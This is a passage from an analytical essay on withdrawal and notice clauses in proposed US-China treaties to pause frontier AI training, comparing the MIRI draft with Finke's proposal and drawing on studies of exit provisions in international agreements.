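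If the United States did give notice, the four-month notice period could still be useful, because it is long enough to inspect a site several times. The terms could require a state that withdraws because it suspects a violation to name the site, and require the accused state to open it to inspectors. If the inspectors found nothing, the United States could revoke its notice without having trained a model. This would work only if its statement of reasons was specific, which is a good argument for adding a specificity requirement to the MIRI draft.

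#### An algorithmic discovery makes the limit obsolete

Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed for training to a hundredth. A legal run at 10²⁴ FLOP could then match one that used to take 10²⁶. The supreme-interest clause would probably cover this, since the discovery concerns AI and could endanger any country.

Article 62 probably would not let a state withdraw because better algorithms had been discovered. The negotiators would have foreseen such discoveries. In a 1973 fisheries case, the International Court of Justice also said that the change must increase the burden of the obligations until performing them becomes something essentially different. Better algorithms would make the cap less protective, but would not make the duty to stay below it any heavier.

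The discovery would also remove much of the reasoning behind both drafts. Finke's four-month waiting period is based on the assumption that a rival needs a new data center to reach the limit. After the discovery, the rival could do dangerous work in buildings it already had, so four months would be too long for a state that felt threatened. The MIRI draft is meant to prevent a departing state from building dangerous AI, but it would let that state keep groups of 16 H100s. One such group could perform 10²² operations in 18 days, which after the discovery would achieve as much as the full cap did before.

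Withdrawing would increase the danger, because it would remove the cap just when each operation had become more valuable. A better response is to lower the cap at once and negotiate, and a state could still withdraw if the talks fail. The MIRI draft allows an emergency cut, but either government could let it lapse after 30 days. The draft also requires review conferences every three years, which would be too infrequent to help.

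### Does an easy exit help or hurt?

States don't know how a long agreement will turn out, and being able to leave makes joining less risky. Koremenos's *(Re)discovering the continent* (2016) argues that uncertainty about the future can keep states from cooperating at all, so they tend to keep the option to escape, renegotiate or withdraw. Meyer (2010), in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, argues that a state that expects to become stronger will often demand either an easier exit or a larger share of the benefits before it joins. If China expects its chip industry to catch up, it might refuse the MIRI draft's exit terms or accept them only in return for a much higher chip ceiling.

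However, an exit that is easy for one party is also easy for its rival, and a pause that may end in three months gives companies reason to keep their teams and construction plans ready for a race. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* finds, using a formal model, that the possibility of exit lowers the best initial level of cooperation. The United States might accept a short training pause with an easy exit but refuse to dismantle anything it would need if China left. In the same model, it is never best to cooperate so little that no party would ever want to leave.

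*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) studied 86 international agreements, 24 of them environmental, and found that those whose members had more incentive to cheat tended to have longer notice periods. Members of an AI pause would have an extreme incentive to cheat, yet Finke's notice period of four months looks short by this comparison, falling at only the 28th percentile of the sample.

The study shows what negotiators chose, but not whether the choice made any state join or stay. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) comes closer to testing the effect on joining. It analysed data on 619 environmental agreements and found that states were more likely to sign when the notice period was relatively long, presumably because a long period also restrains everyone else. A slower exit may therefore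 attract members rather than deter them. But few of the agreements had long notice periods, and signing a fisheries agreement is a much smaller risk than stopping AI development. The paper also did not measure how often states later left.

Peacock and colleagues also found that states prefer types of withdrawal clause they have signed before. The United States and China both belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which use the standard clause with about three months' notice. Both countries would therefore find the MIRI draft's wording familiar, although its demand for their chips would be new to them.

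Easy exit from a pause between only two countries is less dangerous than it first appears, because the treaty ends for both when one leaves, and both can restart on the same day. In the repeated game described earlier, a state that leaves openly gets 1 point, the same as its rival, instead of the 5 it could get by cheating in secret. Open withdrawal gives one side a surprise advantage only if that side has prepared more than the other during the notice period or the months before it. Stockpile limits and inspections should therefore stay in force until the treaty's last day.

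This favors a notice period closer to Finke's four months than to MIRI's twelve, at least while third countries could catch up. If the two governments could reliably keep advanced chips from everyone else, a longer period would hurt them less and leave more time for talks. In either case, giving notice should be easier than cheating for a government that wants to leave.
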